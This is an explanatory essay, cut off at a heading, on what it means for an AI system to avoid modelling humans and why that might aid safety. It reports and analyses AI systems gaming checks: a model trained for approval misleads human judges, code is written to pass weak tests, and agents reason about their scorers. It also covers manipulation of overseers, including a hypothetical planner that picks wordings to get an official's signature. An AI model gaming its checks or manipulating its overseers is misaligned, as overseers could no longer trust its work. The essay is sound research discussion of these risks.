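# Human-independence in AI safety: what it means for a system to avoid human models, and which definitions are useful

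## What counts as a human model

In AI safety, a human-independent system does its work without modelling people. It might prove theorems or design materials while holding no representation of what people want, how they think or how they will react to its output. Some researchers want to build such systems because they expect them to be harder to use for manipulation and easier to check. But people have left traces in almost everything an AI system could learn from or work on, so a ban on modelling people has to define what counts as a human model. Researchers who discuss the idea have used several conflicting definitions.

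Most of the discussion goes back to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar, then at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Kumar and Garrabrant begin with the difficulty of writing down human values. Many designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) avoid this by learning a model of those values from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant call these human models, and they also use the term for models that predict or imitate other aspects of human thinking and behaviour.

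That wording mostly describes designs that use human models on purpose, but the essay also raises concerns about systems that develop them without being designed to. The term has to cover both, so a human model is any part of a system that represents or predicts human preferences, judgements, thinking or behaviour, whether or not anyone designed it to. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter that predicts which messages people will delete and a timetable program that forecasts the morning rush. "Human-independent" means free of human models, or of human influence, in some stated sense, and most of the disagreement is over which sense to use.

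### Actual preferences and evaluation procedures

Kumar and Garrabrant separate actual preferences from evaluation procedures, a distinction that talk of "human preferences" tends to blur. Actual preferences are what people want on reflection, and people may lack full access to them. Evaluation procedures are the stand-ins people use in practice, such as approval or a judgment that something looks good, made with limited information and time. On this account, human models are models of evaluation procedures. A program that very accurately predicts whether a person will say yes or no to a described outcome has learned the person's answers, so if the person would say yes to a well-presented disaster, the program will predict yes.

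Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its builders think they have probably solved the safety problems. They run the system in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) on invented city data, then on stranger invented data to see how it handles unfamiliar cases. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The builders must now decide whether to run the system on the real city's data and construct what it proposes. Their actual preferences concern how well the network would serve the city, but their evaluation procedure is to have people read the proposal. A design could win the readers' approval and still serve the city badly. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that this approval is stronger evidence of a good design if the system produced it without modelling people.

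It helps to fill the example in with some invented particulars, because people enter it by three routes.

One place human models can enter is the task. The transit network is for human use, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it seems hard to specify such a task without modelling humans at all. An engineer can turn part of what counts as good service into numbers, such as no home more than 800 metres from a stop and no wait longer than six minutes. The program then receives a distance limit with no information about how people travel, but the limit is 800 metres rather than eight kilometres because people have to walk to the stop.

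A system can also acquire a human model from its data. A planner needs counts of journeys by hour and district, and a program that uses them to forecast crowding has a human model in the wide sense, even if it contains nothing about anyone's opinions. Transcripts of old planning inquiries would also give the program information about opinions, because they record which arguments persuaded officials.

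The last way information about humans can enter the program is through the evaluation of its output. Even if the task and the data contain no such information, a panel of engineers and officials will read the final design. The panel's judgement enters the program if the builders train it on the panel's ratings, but not if they only read the output.

The distinction between preferences and procedures is easy to draw for transit. One commenter on the essay objected that a good network can be described briefly in terms of travel time and reliability, without mentioning anyone's opinion, whereas human values in general have no such description. On this view, "actual preferences" may be a theoretical abstraction rather than something separate that a model could fail to capture. The objection seems right about the hard cases, but the distinction is still usable wherever people can later check a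 result against something other than their first impression, as a city can once the trains are running.

### Why the question arose

Most methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, learn from human judgement. In learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce outputs that people rate highly. In iterated distillation and amplification, developers train a system on the work of humans assisted by earlier versions of that system, then repeat the process with the new version as the assistant. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that human modelling is part of the basic set-up in the usual formulations of amplification, debate and several related methods. They add that some of the technical results might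 still hold if a purely algorithmic judge replaced the human one.

Today's leading models are even further from human-independence, because their developers train them on vast amounts of human text, and a program that predicts what people write next will pick up a good deal about the writers. Definitions of human-independence therefore describe either a different kind of system or a restriction on current ones, such as limits on their training data or the problems they may work on. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest a system of the first kind, an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program. They think it would be much less likely to develop human models than an AI trained on human text and video.

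### Ontologies and concepts

Some of the definitions are about a system's ontology, a term the literature borrows from philosophy to mean the set of concepts in which a system represents the world. A concept here is whatever allows the system to treat many different things as instances of one kind. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024), an essay from XLab, the University of Chicago's existential-risk laboratory, describes several possible ontologies. A system might represent the world as atoms in a void, in the terms of classical or quantum physics, or as tables, chairs and people. It might use more than one of these, as humans do.

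Ontology differs from belief. In XLab's example, someone who learns that there is a dog called Fido gains a belief, while someone who concludes that the whole category of dogs was an illusion changes their ontology.

It is hard to find out which ontology a system has. The usual way to learn another person's ontology is to ask, which works if they are honest, have a language and roughly share the questioner's ontology. With a dog, observers attribute whatever concepts make its behaviour easiest to explain, and they may never learn whether it has a concept of a human being. With an AI system, researchers might also be able to read the ontology off its internal representations, though XLab leaves open whether this is feasible, or even coherent.

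A human model also doesn't have to contain the concept of a human. XLab raises the possibility that a system could predict what a person will do using a strange model of its own, with none of the abstractions people use for one another. If a transit planner forecast crowding on a platform by treating the passengers as a fluid, the fluid model would still be a human model by the definition above.

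### Three questions about a concept

Kumar and Garrabrant write about "human-independent tasks" without saying exactly what the tasks must be independent of. Applied to concepts, the phrase conflates three questions: whether the concept is about humans, whether the system learned it from humans, and whether it depends on human needs and senses. A concept depends on them if a creature with other needs and senses would draw its boundary elsewhere or not have the concept at all. XLab illustrates this dependence with an alien observer who lands on Earth and finds that much of what people classify is not salient to it. This three-way split is a reconstruction. It is useful because the answers can differ for the same concept, as four ordinary concepts show.

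| Concept | About humans? | Can a system learn it without human data? | Does it depend on human needs or senses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | No | Not on the observer's side |
| Temperature | No | Probably | No |
| Green | No | Only with sensors like human eyes | Yes |
| King safety in chess | No | Yes | Only through the rules of the game |

Money depends entirely on people, because a coin is money only as long as people accept it. Any system learning the concept therefore needs data about how people trade. Yet an observer with quite different appetites and organs who watched that trade would probably identify money much as an economist does, since what counts as money depends on the trading rather than on the observer's body.

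People first knew temperature as warmth on the skin, but it is a property of gases and metals whether or not anyone touches them. There is good evidence that a machine could discover it unaided, although the evidence concerns entropy, a related quantity that cannot fall in an insulated system. In *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025) simulated 500 to 2,000 gas particles in an insulated box while a piston compressed and released them. They trained a neural network to pick the later of two very short videos of the particles, and it was right about 95% of the time on simulations it had not seen. The network reduced each video to a single number that behaved like entropy. Two gases with the same large-scale history but different particle positions got almost the same value.

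The network found entropy, a quantity closely related to temperature, from pictures of moving discs. The physicists gave it no human text or judgement, but their choices helped it. They chose a question about the order of time, which can be answered using entropy, and an architecture that had to give its answer through one number. They also drew the particles' starting velocities from a distribution that has temperature as a parameter.

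The word "green" describes leaves, paint and light, but the human eye determines which colours count as green. People have three kinds of colour receptor, so physically different mixtures of wavelengths can look like the same green, and an animal with other receptors would sort the same paints differently. The colours an ordinary digital camera records also depend on the human eye, because its makers chose its red, green and blue filters to suit human vision.

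A system trained only on text can still learn some of the structure of human colour perception. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared how such systems represent colour words with how people perceive the colours. Counts of which words occur together matched human perception to some extent, and language models matched it more closely. But *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports that models that learn from language alone have impoverished knowledge of what people sense and do with their bodies. Even so, a model can pick up some information about human vision by reading about lawns, and a search for concepts *about* people would miss it.

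King safety, a chess player's term for how well the king is sheltered from attack, is the most instructive of the four, because a system has learned chess without human games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple linear predictors could recover many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. The paper also used sets of human concepts to predict the network's evaluation of positions. The count of pieces mattered most early in training, and king safety became an important predictor only relatively late.

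This does not establish that AlphaZero has the human concept. The method detects correlation, as McGrath and colleagues stress, so the network might encode the information without using it as a player does. AlphaZero also weighs king safety differently from human players. In positions that *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) analyses, it advances the pawns that shelter its king, or leaves the king in the centre, to gain space and activate its pieces, where human players tend to move the king to safety quickly.

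The concept of king safety depends on human purposes indirectly, through the rules of chess. As XLab says of chess concepts generally, people made the game, and nobody would think of a pawn without already playing it. Once the rules are fixed, any learner can discover that an exposed king loses.

### Five conceptions of human-independence

The proposals for making "human-independent" precise fall into five groups, according to what they restrict.

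- Vocabulary. On the physics-only definition, a system is human-independent if its ontology contains only the entities and laws of fundamental physics; XLab mentions such a limit as a way to make human psychology harder to model.
- Convergence. A system is human-independent if its concepts are convergent, meaning that many different capable learners would form them from the same world. The idea rests on what John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, calls natural abstraction.
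- Training data. The alternate-universe test, from the researcher who writes as davidad, asks that the training inputs be just as likely in a universe with different minds and different physics.
- Information held. A system is more human-independent the lower the mutual information between its knowledge and facts about people, that is, the fewer bits of uncertainty about people its knowledge would remove.
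- Reasoning. A system is human-independent if it does not reason about people while it works, whatever it might be able to work out about them.

A transit-planning system that works only from journey counts and a travel-time target fails the physics-only definition, because a bus stop is not an entity of fundamental physics. It also fails the alternate-universe test, because other minds in other bodies would make other journeys. It holds some information about people, though far less than a model trained on their writing. Whether it reasons about people depends on whether forecasting a crowded platform counts as reasoning about them.

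## The purposes that avoiding human models is meant to serve

A transit planner can satisfy one of the five definitions and fail another, so choosing between them requires some idea of what the restriction is for. A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay argued that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, so if a definition gives impractical results, researchers should go back to the hazards and find a better definition.

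According to Kumar and Garrabrant, human models make a system's work harder to check and its bugs more dangerous, since a faulty system might pursue a garbled version of human values, manipulate people or attract threats. They also warn that human models may lead a system to contain a mind that can suffer, or an agent that nobody intended to create. These are all reasons to avoid human models, but they call for systems with different properties.

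### Independent audits

In the transit example, the audit is the inspectors' reading of the proposed design. An audit is independent if nothing has shaped the design to satisfy the judgement that checks it. If the system models people, Kumar and Garrabrant expect its design to be partly good transit and partly good at winning approval. Where these two aims conflict, they expect the design to favour approval, because the inspectors have only their own judgement to go by.

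Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of the system's designs are good, and good designs pass inspection 90% of the time. If a share *b* of the bad designs also pass, then

P(good | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *b*).

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 designs, 200 are good and 800 are bad. The inspectors pass 180 of the good ones. If the system has no information about the inspectors, perhaps 5% of the bad designs also pass, which is 40, so 180 of the 220 designs that pass are good, or 82%. If the system knows what inspectors like, perhaps 60% of the bad designs pass, which is 480, so only 180 of 660 are good, or 27%. The inspectors are equally careful in both cases, but in the second a pass is only weak evidence that a design is good.

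A system could fairly easily get bad designs past the inspectors 60% of the time. Suppose that it cannot find a good design on four tasks out of five, and that each bad draft has an independent 5% chance of passing. If it writes 18 drafts for each of these tasks and uses an accurate model of the inspectors to pick one that will pass, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. (On the other tasks nearly every submission would now pass, so a design that passed would have a 29% chance of being good, rather than 27%.) With a thousand drafts practically everything passes, so the chance that a passing design is good falls to 20%, the same as before inspection.

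Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing human models does not remove the problem. When inspectors reject a flawed design, the builders debug the system and submit another, so the process selects for designs that get past inspection. By the same arithmetic, if the builders submit up to five times and debugging never helps the system find a good design where it had none, about 23% of the bad cases eventually pass, and a design that passes has a 52% chance of being good. The assumption about debugging is pessimistic, since debugging often does fix things. Kumar and Garrabrant reply that this outside pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system that models its inspectors can optimise against them with every draft. The arithmetic supports them, but a fall from 82% to 52% is still a large loss for builders who avoid human models.

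The check can also drift. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluator that developed together with the skills it judged. After researchers removed the anchors on the evaluation, a metric for generated reports returned a pass almost every time, although a separate skill score improved.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if builders rely on a system to have learned correctly that people prefer not to be fooled, they are assuming part of what the audit was supposed to check. They are responding to the objection that a good model of people's preferences would include this one, so the system would respect it.

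A commenter proposed a way to keep human models and still get some independence. The system would form many different models that fit the record of what people approved, then choose a design that every model classifies as acceptable. The builders could also hold back half the models as a test. The method would work if, for every design that people would reject on reflection, at least one model classified it as unacceptable. This seems a serious alternative to a ban, though that condition is hard to confirm in advance.

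There is experimental evidence that training a model for approval leads people to accept more of its bad work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to give answers that people would approve of, then gave human judges three minutes to check each answer against a long passage. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training, the judges accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before and 65.1% after. The model's accuracy barely changed. With a different reward, learned from the preferences of users of a public chatbot site, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

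Wen and colleagues used no human ratings to train the model in their programming experiment. In a pilot study, they had noticed that people usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the judges devised. The reward was a mechanical rule about software, but it was also a human model in the wide sense because it predicted how people check code.

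The models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than current leading systems. Both the trained and untrained versions had learned from human text, so the experiments measure what optimising for approval adds and can't show how a system with no human models would have done.

The same failure can occur when the inspector is an AI. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how, when AI judges have no reference answer to compare against, training can make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Recent systems also reason about how they will be scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found this in OpenAI agents facing an automated scorer.

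An independent audit requires that nothing in how an output is produced selects it for the auditor's approval, whether the auditor is a person or a program. The system may hold any amount of information about the people who will use its design, or even about the auditor, as long as that information does not steer the design towards approval. Kumar and Garrabrant express this requirement as low mutual information between the outputs and the auditing process. "Process" has to mean the auditor's standards here. If it meant the auditor's verdicts, a system that fooled the auditor every time would meet the requirement perfectly, because a verdict that is always "pass" has zero mutual information with the outputs.

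### Distance from manipulation

The audit argument extends to anything a system might do that people would object to, such as breaking into a secure computer, hiding what it is doing or manipulating its operators. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that all of these are much easier with a good model of human psychology, which the system can use to predict what people will overlook. They add that human modelling is very close to human manipulation "in design space", meaning that a small mistake by the builders could give them a system that manipulates people instead of one that only models them. For example, a program that accurately predicts how officials will react to a proposal needs only a small change to start choosing proposals for the reactions they will get.

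One commenter thought this was magical thinking. Suppose a data scientist in a police department fits a simple statistical model to old case files to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Clearly, no one should stop the project because the model is close in design space to one that plans the perfect crime. Kumar and Garrabrant could reply that closeness matters only for systems that can already plan and act, and a formula that outputs a probability does neither. But that reply narrows the claim, since many human models in the wide sense would then be harmless in this respect.

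Current AI systems are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The AI systems shifted opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

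The AI's advantage seems to have come from how many claims it could make, which fits poorly with the argument about psychological models. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with those limits and about 37 without them. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness, and accurate claims alone predicted it less well. People mostly could not tell which persuaders had given them false information. The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

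Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could use persuasion on the people who audit them. Their results suggest that much of the persuasive effect would come from the volume of information. A transit-planning system with no psychological model could still overwhelm its inspectors with metrics and supporting arguments, and a limit on the length of its proposals might protect them where a ban on human models would not. The study can't be used to determine how much a psychological model adds to persuasion, because all the AI systems in it had learned from human text.

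#### Garrabrant's argument from drawing a line

In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant said the essay had left out what he now saw as the strongest reason for avoiding human models. He still thought a system that models people might come to manipulate them, but he was more worried that overseers would be unable to tell the modeling from the manipulation.

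Garrabrant thought that people might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, given a serious effort over perhaps twenty years. He saw no hope of distinguishing a very capable system that models its overseers to manipulate them from one that models them for a legitimate purpose. The transit planner, for example, needs the same predictions about an official's objections whether it means to answer them or to distract the official from them. If overseers forbid all thinking about people, they have to police only the boundary between people and other subjects, which Garrabrant considers much easier to find.

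Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a system's intended task comes closer to manipulation, but he was considerably more optimistic about oversight in general. The methods he had in mind were training on deliberately difficult cases, searching a network for internal signs of deception, and examining what a system would have done in other circumstances. He also had some hope, with caveats, that training usually produces the behaviour its designers intend.

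Shah also doubted that very capable systems would remain ignorant of people. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat more capable than people could not successfully turn on them if it knew nothing about them. But he thought a far more capable system with its own goals might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about people. Garrabrant replied that he did not want anyone to rely on such systems forever.

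He also acknowledged that his own approach carries a safety risk. Without human guidance on how to reason, a system has to discover its own methods, which may be alien and hard to follow. He thought the two risks were different in kind and that researchers should study both. His disagreement with Shah is mostly about oversight. If Shah is right, overseers can catch manipulative reasoning directly, and a ban on human models sacrifices usefulness for little gain. Garrabrant's view implies that the ban may be the only restriction overseers can enforce.

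For this purpose, the system must not reason about people while it works, and its overseers must be able to confirm that it doesn't. It can contain facts about people as long as it never uses them. Reasoning about agents in general probably breaks the condition, since a system could use it to outwit its operators without knowing that they are human. Shah and Garrabrant both leaned towards forbidding such reasoning.

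### Harmless failure when there are bugs

Programmers can make mistakes when implementing even a correct theory of safe AI. Kumar and Garrabrant reason that a bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, in ways nobody planned. If that knowledge includes what people want, the faulty behaviour may depend on that too. Their toy example is a system whose objective has the wrong sign, so that it pursues the opposite of what its builders intended. They would rather such a system's objective concerned something abstract, such as solving puzzles, than what people want.

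Something like this had happened by the autumn of the same year. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how the company trained a language model to continue passages of text in a style that human raters preferred. The training used a reward that reflected the raters' preferences and a penalty that kept the model from drifting too far from natural language. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to write natural language that would get the lowest ratings.

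A bug reversed the reward for a language model that OpenAI was training on human ratings, so the model learned to write text that raters would score badly. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only when training had finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggested that raters should have had a way to stop the training.

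This incident with an early model illustrates the mechanism that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. The raters' instructions conveyed to the model what people found objectionable, and the reversed sign made the model aim for it. The same mistake in a theorem prover would presumably have produced useless proofs. Nobody was harmed, and a single incident can't show how often such bugs occur.

But "harmless" is too strong a word for very capable systems. A machine that converts all available resources into hardware for solving puzzles would kill people without any attitude towards them. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people.

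Commenters on the essay disputed even this weaker claim. One thought that a system maximising paperclips would typically fail by causing extinction, while a system maximising something close to happiness would be likely to fail by causing something like torture. Another doubted that the second system was worse, because a system with almost the right values might keep enough compassion to avoid causing pain, while nothing in the paperclip maximiser's values would stop it from threatening others with suffering. Neither had evidence, and which system is worse depends on the errors builders are likely to make.

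The bug argument requires that the system hold little information about what people want or fear. Restricting how the system uses that information is not enough, because a bug may remove the restriction. The argument from audits is less demanding, since it requires only that the system's knowledge not shape its output towards passing the audit.

### Fewer targets for threats

If a system cares about human values, someone can extract concessions from it by threatening to hurt people. Kumar and Garrabrant class this as a risk from inadequate security. It arises even if the builders have encoded the values perfectly, and encoding them more accurately makes the system more responsive to such threats.

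One reply is that this has little to do with bugs or human models. Anyone with goals can face a threat to thwart them, and a system that cares only about proving theorems could face a threat to destroy its proofs. That is true, but carrying out that threat would destroy only some proofs. The commenter who raised the objection suggested surrogate goals as a partial remedy. The builders would give the system another goal that matters to nobody else, in the hope that threats would target that goal instead of people.

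The system might also make threats itself. It would be bad at this without knowledge of human minds, but the same commenter doubted that a system could match people's general abilities and still lack that knowledge. Another participant replied that the first useful systems might not need the full range of human abilities. A system could be excellent at physics and engineering and still be unable to work out what would frighten someone.

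To avoid becoming a target for threats, a system must not have goals that include human welfare or other things people value. It could still know a great deal about human suffering, because threatening to cause suffering would give no leverage over a system whose goals gave it no reason to prevent it. Preventing the system from making threats itself would require it to lack the relevant knowledge about people, as in the argument from bugs.

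### No mistreatment of simulated minds

The purposes so far depend on information about people leaking into a system's output, behaviour or goals. The remaining two depend on the possibility that a system will create something like a person when it models people.

"Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that many computations might produce such beings, for example beings that feel pain or pleasure. A model of a human may share whatever property makes humans matter morally. A system might simulate residents to predict how they would react to losing their homes to a new railway. If the simulations were detailed enough, the system might cause real distress each time it considered a route.

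The risk that a human model might itself have feelings applies to detailed simulations, and there is no agreed test for how much detail is too much. Most human models are much simpler. A table of journey counts, for example, predicts what commuters will do, and there is no reason to think it feels anything. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that systems that model humans seem more likely to run into this problem than systems that don't.

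The argument also applies to animals. One commenter, citing the legal scholar Gary Francione, held that how we may treat a being depends on whether it can feel, and that its intelligence is morally irrelevant. If so, a system that simulated the evolution of animals might commit mind crime without modelling any people.

Avoiding mind crime requires that no computation in the system simulate a mind, human or not, in enough detail for the simulation to have experiences. Counting the bits of information the system holds about people would be a poor check, because a long record of people's answers can contain a lot of information about them without simulating anyone.

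### No unexpected agents inside the system

Humans choose actions for their results, and the best predictor of such choices may be a component that chooses in the same way. Kumar and Garrabrant describe how a system that predicts humans could end up with such a component. Predicting a goal-directed reasoner can become a search through many possible predictors, some of which are goal-directed reasoners themselves. Training might select one of these because it predicts accurately, even though its goals differ from those of the builders. The system would then contain an agent that nobody had designed, and that agent might predict well only while doing so served its own goals.

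Kumar and Garrabrant think that human modelling makes unwanted agents only slightly more likely to arise. Garrabrant's remarks in 2021 suggest that avoiding human models could even make the problem worse. A system that learns from people how to reason can take over some of their methods. Without that help, it has to search a larger space of possible ways to reason, and he acknowledged that unwanted agents are more of a problem in such a search. He was also unsure whether a system could do very powerful work in any field without some reasoning about agents.

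This purpose requires that no part of the system pursue goals its builders did not give it. Having no information about humans would not guarantee this, because a search for better ways to prove theorems might also produce a part with such goals.

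## Restricting a system's concepts to fundamental physics

A system that met the physics-only definition would represent a city as particles or quantum fields changing according to a few equations. It would have no concept of a passenger, a complaint or a bus. XLab mentions the idea in one sentence and hopes the restriction would make people harder for the system to model, and therefore harder to manipulate.

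XLab does not develop the proposal, so the argument for it and the case against it are both reconstructions. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. Builders can give a system an ontology of fundamental physics and keep it from acquiring any other.
2. That ontology contains no psychological concepts.
3. A system without psychological concepts cannot easily predict or manipulate people.
4. The system can still do useful work.

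Nobody is likely to dispute that fundamental physics has no term for belief or embarrassment. The other premises all run into trouble.

### Predicting people by physics alone

People are made of the same kinds of particles as everything else, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person's particles, and of whatever reaches their eyes and ears, would predict what the person says and does, even if the simulator had no concept of a person.

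In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth imagined an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains simulated people somewhere, but the AI never reasons in terms of people. Another participant assumed that the AI would have to think in human terms to hold a conversation. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, replied that it could simulate what would follow from each sound its loudspeaker might make, then make the sounds that led to its target outcome. He does not expect real systems to work this way.

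An AI whose only concepts are those of fundamental physics could manipulate people without having a concept of manipulation. Suppose it plans transit networks, and its objective is for a particular pen to leave ink on a particular form, which is how an official approves a plan. It could simulate ten thousand wordings of its proposal and submit one that leads the official to sign, and an engineer who searched its ontology for "official" or "approval" would find neither concept.

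Philosophers discussed a similar case decades earlier. According to Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), people usually predict one another by treating the other person as a rational agent, working out what that agent ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Robert Nozick had objected by imagining Martians so good at physics that they don't need the intentional stance. They see swarms of subatomic particles where people see brokers and bids on Wall Street, and they can predict days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average.

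Dennett answers that the Martians would still be missing something real. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they might not see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This may well succeed as a defense of the reality of beliefs, which is Dennett's purpose. It offers little reassurance about a physics-only AI, though, because an AI that can simulate the result of any sentence can try sentences one at a time until it finds one that works, without knowing what the successful sentences have in common.

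Dennett also doubts that the Martians could lack psychological concepts. He imagines one of them competing with a human to predict events, but points out that the story is flawed because a Martian who competes with someone must already treat that opponent as having beliefs and desires. He concludes that the Martians might fail to recognise people as intentional systems but must have the concept, since beings that observe, theorise and communicate see themselves that way. If he is right, a capable physics-only system may be impossible, because it would acquire concepts such as belief and goal from its own case and could then apply them to its operators. The argument is more convincing for an AI that negotiates with people than for an isolated theorem prover, which may not need to model itself.

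The restriction could also increase the risk of mind crime. A system with ordinary psychological concepts can predict residents' objections to a new railway from a rule about what people tend to dislike, but a physics-only system would have to simulate the residents' brains. If any human model can suffer, a particle-by-particle simulation of a distressed person very likely can.

### What the restriction excludes

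The physics-only definition also excludes many concepts that don't represent what people want or how they think. Temperature is a property of very large numbers of particles, not of any single particle. A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects an organism's traits, and a bridge is a structure that carries a load across a gap. A system that used any of these concepts would fail the definition, as would Kuroyanagi and Yuge's neural network, which learned something like entropy.

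A system therefore doesn't have to be physics-only to be free of human models. It would also be very hard to get useful work out of a physics-only system, as an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggests. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) gives the measurements. A board has a square hole one inch on a side and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains this easily. The peg is narrower than the square hole, but its face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round hole. The explanation also assumes that the peg and the board are rigid.

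Putnam held that a description of every particle in the peg and board would not explain the result, because it would bury the relevant facts in irrelevant detail. According to Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism*, Putnam accepts in the 1973 version of the argument that someone might deduce the result from such a description, and denies only that the deduction would explain it.

Lugg and Sober object to this. Lugg points out that reducing one science to another may require only that the results can be derived, even if the derivation is not illuminating. Sober thinks the particle story does explain the result, though at greater length than Putnam wants, while the peg's color would not explain it at all. He draws an analogy to smoking, where different cigarettes may contain different carcinogens but the chemistry is still relevant to why smokers get cancer.

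These seem fair criticisms of Putnam's claim about explanation, but they don't make a physics-only machine any more practical. If the wooden peg is replaced with a steel one of the same size, a system that has the concepts of shape and rigidity can reuse its answer, while one that has only particles has to start again with a new arrangement of about 10²⁴ atoms. Sober accepts, for the sake of argument, that the large-scale generalisation covers more cases. Lugg adds that even a thorough reductionist can consistently want scientists to put much more effort into the higher-level sciences. A reductionist can likewise think it foolish to build a machine with no concept of a peg.

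### Why a real machine has to compress

Defenders of the definition could reply that a physics-only system is safe in practice because no real computer will ever be able to simulate a person from particles, as Nozick's Martians can.

They would be right about the computing resources required. The simplest quantum objects, such as an electron's spin, have two basic states. *Preparing Pre-College Students for the Second Quantum Revolution* (2023) explains that writing down a general quantum state of five such objects takes 32 numbers. Physicists call these numbers amplitudes and use them to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. Every additional object doubles the count, so *N* objects need 2ᴺ amplitudes. For 300 objects, far fewer than the particles in a single cell, that comes to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *When will we have a quantum computer?* (2019) puts the number of particles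 in the universe at about 10⁸⁰, so a computer would have to store some 20 billion amplitudes for every particle in the universe.

Laughlin and Pines (2000) make the same point about ordinary matter in *The Theory of Everything*. Physicists know the equation that governs nearly everything on the human scale, and its solutions for isolated atoms and small molecules agree closely with experiment. But nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles, and Laughlin and Pines say no computer ever will.

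Simulating people from particles may not always be out of reach, because the computing resources required grow exponentially only on classical computers. A quantum computer would store the particles' state in quantum objects of its own. *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) argues that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate the processes that quantum field theory describes. *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018) likewise treats simulating many-particle systems as the natural place to look for problems that are hard for classical computers and easy for quantum ones. Even so, an adult body contains nearly 10²⁸ atoms, and simulating a particular person would require data on how those atoms were arranged at the start. Such a simulation is not a realistic danger with any machine that engineers now know how to build.

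This defence applies equally to everything else, because a machine that can't simulate a person from particles can't simulate a bridge or a cup of tea that way either. To do anything useful, it has to describe the world more compactly than particle by particle.

#### Patterns in the Game of Life

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the idea of a briefer description precise by saying that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described with less information than it takes to list every item. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a simulated world invented by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off. The world's entire physics is one rule, which determines each cell's state at the next tick of the clock from how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If three are on, the cell will be on. If two are on, the cell stays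 as it is. Otherwise, it will be off.

Cells in this world never move, because each is a fixed place on the grid, but a five-cell shape called a glider reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks. To predict where a lone glider will be after 4,000 ticks, a program that has the concept of a glider can divide by four and answer that it will be 1,000 cells along the diagonal. A program that has only the concept of a cell must apply the rule to each of about a million cells 4,000 times, which is four billion applications. It could save some of that work by skipping empty regions. It could save nearly all of it by noticing that the same shape keeps reappearing in a new place, but then it would have the concept of a glider.

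Larger patterns can be easier to predict with different concepts. Conway's world can in principle contain a computer built out of gliders and similar shapes, and Dennett imagines one that plays chess against itself. He cites an estimate that a self-reproducing version of such a computer would take up about 10¹³ cells. Observers who realised that the pattern played chess could predict what it would do next by working out the best move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. They would be treating the pattern as an agent that wants to win, even though the only law of its world is a rule about neighbouring cells.

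#### Forbidding or admitting higher-level concepts

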